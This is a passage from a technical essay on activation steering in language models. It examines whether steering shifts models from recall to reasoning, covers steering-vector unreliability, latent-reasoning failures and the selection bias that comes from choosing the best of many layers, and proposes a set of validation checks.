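These results cover one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The design may also have made copying the natural activation likely to fail. The vectors came from attention heads in layers after the steered layer. At the steered layer, the last token may not yet have received the task information from the examples, so copying its activation would transfer very little. The experiment shows that steering can work without recreating a natural activation, but it doesn't rule out that steering sometimes recreates one.

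### The same tests for a reasoning direction

Pushes of at most 0.15r, like those in Hong and colleagues' GSM-Symbolic chart, can still be larger than the natural change between a model recalling the answer to a question and the same model working it out. This is because r is the difference between two sets of different questions, which may be much larger than that change. If r has length 20 and the natural change has length 1, a push of 0.15r is three times the natural size.

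Researchers could measure the natural change by training a model to memorise wrong answers to some altered word problems that it can already solve. The model before this training calculates the answer, while the model afterwards recalls it, and the question is identical. They could then try to restore the calculated answer in three ways:

- Copy the earlier model's activation for the same question into the later model, at the layer they steer.
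- Add the reasoning vector at the size of the difference between those two activations.
- Add vectors of that size for other tasks, such as translation.

If the first two work and the third doesn't, steering probably returns the model to something like its earlier state. The training also changes the model's weights, so the researchers would need to check that copying activations between the two versions works on problems that neither has memorised.

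Editing an intermediate value would test whether the model calculates its answer. In the original shrimp problem, peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing 30, which makes 45. If an experimenter changes the internal 15 to 20, a model that calculates should answer 50, or 10 if the question asks for the difference between the two times. Suppose the answer changes to match the edit on 80% of new problems and 10% of memorised ones. If steering raises the 10% to nearly 80%, it has restored the calculation. If steering improves accuracy but the answer still matches the edit on only 10% of memorised problems, the correct answers come from some other process. It is hard to find where a model holds the intermediate value, and researchers have managed it mostly in small models trained for one task.

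Experimenters should also check whether the steered activations resemble any that the model produces naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions, including ones based on a mean difference, often move activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But it can activate pathways that are normally inactive, and these may happen to produce the behaviour the experimenter hoped for. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line led to outputs far from the model's natural ones, while following the curved surface on which natural activations lie kept the outputs close to them.

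### Averages and individual questions

An average gain can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. On average the vectors made the target answer more likely, but for about a third of the questions they made it less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

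The same gain in accuracy could come from very different changes in the answers. On 1,000 questions, a gain of 4 percentage points could mean that steering corrected 40 answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 240 and spoiled 200. The first would fit a consistent move from recall to reasoning, while the second looks more like a large disturbance that helps slightly more often than it harms. Researchers who have the answers with and without steering can report both counts without further experiments.

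Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict which steering vectors will be unreliable. The first is how well the individual examples agree on a direction. For each pair of examples, Braun subtracted the negative activation from the positive one and measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. The second is how well the vector separates positive from negative activations, relative to the spread within each group. Vectors with low agreement or poor separation tended to have smaller effects and more reversals.

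Disagreement among the differences also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have length 4, but their average, (2, 2), has length 2.83. Dividing the average length of the differences by the length of their average gives 4 / 2.83, or 1.41. This ratio would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way. In Braun's data, it was about 2 for the most steerable sets and more than 4 for the least steerable.

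Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well on average and mostly struggled on the same sets of questions. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

Hong and colleagues' direction separates recall questions from inference questions well, at least among the questions used to build it. Its agreement is unknown because those questions don't come in pairs. Braun's findings may also not apply directly, because Braun's pairs contrast two answers to the same question, whereas Hong and colleagues contrast two kinds of question. With matched pairs of recall and inference questions, researchers could calculate the agreement before steering.

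*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by cause. In the most common kind, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the group of concepts being steered, the prompt's activations had a negative projection on the steering direction. If this also holds for reasoning, steering would fail most often on questions whose activations lie far toward the memory side, which are the questions it is meant to shift toward reasoning. In another 10 to 27% of failures, the model was highly sensitive to any change in its activations.

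### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason without writing words, by feeding an internal activation back in as the next input. In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) compared models that take five of these hidden steps with models that reason in text. Huang and Qi tried to change the sentiment, political stance or truthfulness of the answer, and used an AI judge to measure how often they succeeded.

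| Model and way of reasoning | Sentiment | Politics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, in text | 46.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, in hidden steps | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, in text | 33.0% | 25.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, in hidden steps | 14.0% | 17.0% | 36.0% |

The vector had moved the activations about equally far in both cases. At the highest strength on the political task, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B was 11.9 standard deviations for text and 13.4 for hidden steps. A probe could still read the relevant property from the hidden steps, with an AUC of at least 0.84, but the answer hardly changed.

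Huang and Qi suggest that steering loses its effect when the model switches from hidden steps to words. The model's next-token predictions change abruptly at this point, but smoothly in the models that reason in text. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in opposite directions just before the switch had 27 to 70 times less effect on word probabilities in the hidden version than in the text version. However, the two versions have different weights, so their training could explain the difference. Stricter judging also narrowed the gap in success rates.

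Although none of these experiments steered between recall and reasoning, they show that a failed steering experiment is poor evidence that a model lacks the targeted property. They also show that a vector that works in models that reason in text may not work in models that reason in hidden states.

### Choosing the best of sixteen layers

Steering can also appear to work when it does nothing. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with or without steering. A researcher steers it at each of 16 layers, tests every layer on the same 500 questions, and reports the best result, which may be above 50% by chance.

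Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a rule of thumb for how much the difference between two models' scores varies by chance. If p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions,

standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.0224

or 2.24 percentage points. At any one layer, the expected gain is zero. But if the 16 gains vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.766 standard errors above zero, which is about 3.9 points. The researcher would report a gain of this size for a useless vector, and trying more settings makes it larger:

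| Settings tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.3 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.9 points |
| 32 | 2.07 | 4.6 points |

The real figure would usually be lower, because Wang's rule describes comparisons between different models, and a small push changes fewer answers than switching models. If steering changes one answer in ten, with improvements and losses equally likely, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7 questions (1.4 points), and the best of 16 layers gains 2.5 points. Neighbouring layers also tend to change the same answers, which lowers this gain further.

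A steering vector that lowers a model's score can appear to raise it when the measurement is noisy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that if a change truly lowers a score by one point and the measurement noise is also one point, the change appears to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 points on average.

Comparisons between published models have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that picking the top score overstates the winner's ability by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. To check their correction for this bias, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. If a researcher splits a steering experiment the same way, choosing the layer on 250 questions and measuring the gain on the other 250, the expected gain from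 a useless vector is zero again, but the standard error rises to 3.2 points. Tuning on separate questions avoids this increase. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its vectors from 100 training problems, chooses the strength on a held-out set, and tests on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

### Checks for a shift from recall to inference

Five checks together would make a good case that steering has moved a model from recall to inference.

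| Check | What to do | Result that supports a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | Fix the layer, strength and sign on other questions | The gain remains |
| Random directions | Tune at least 19 random vectors of the same length in the same way, and add some vectors for other tasks | The reasoning vector beats all or nearly all of them |
| Output length | Make the model answer at once, or give it ample room to finish, both with and without steering | Steering still helps at equal length |
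| Altered questions | Test familiar problems and equally difficult variants | The gain is larger on the variants |
| Factual accuracy | Ask for facts that reasoning can't supply | Accuracy stays about the same |

Comparing only steered and unsteered answers of equal length isn't enough to control for output length. Hard problems lead to longer answers, so this could compare easy problems in one group with hard ones in the other. Requiring an immediate answer avoids this problem, but it tests only the computation the model does before writing anything.

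If steering makes a model calculate answers it would otherwise recall, its score should rise on altered problems and fall on familiar ones, rather than improve on both. Suppose a model remembers the correct answers to 20% of the familiar problems and calculates the rest with 60% accuracy. It gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the familiar problems right. On the altered versions, the remembered answers are wrong, so it gets only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% right. If steering makes it calculate every answer with the same accuracy, it scores 60% on both sets, which is 8 points lower on the familiar problems and 12 points higher on the altered ones.

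Better calculation without any change in recall would raise GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic scores by the same amount. In Hong and colleagues' results, a positive α raised both scores. The vector may have reduced recall and improved calculation at once, but if the model had only switched from correctly remembered answers to calculation that was no more reliable than before, its GSM8K score would not have risen.

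Factual accuracy matters because a vector could suppress remembered answers by damaging the model's knowledge. Memory scores fell in Hong and colleagues' models as α rose, which is consistent with their theory of a balance between reasoning and recall, but damage to recall could also explain it. Asking the same factual questions with the answer supplied in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy still falls, the vector is interfering with more than stored facts.
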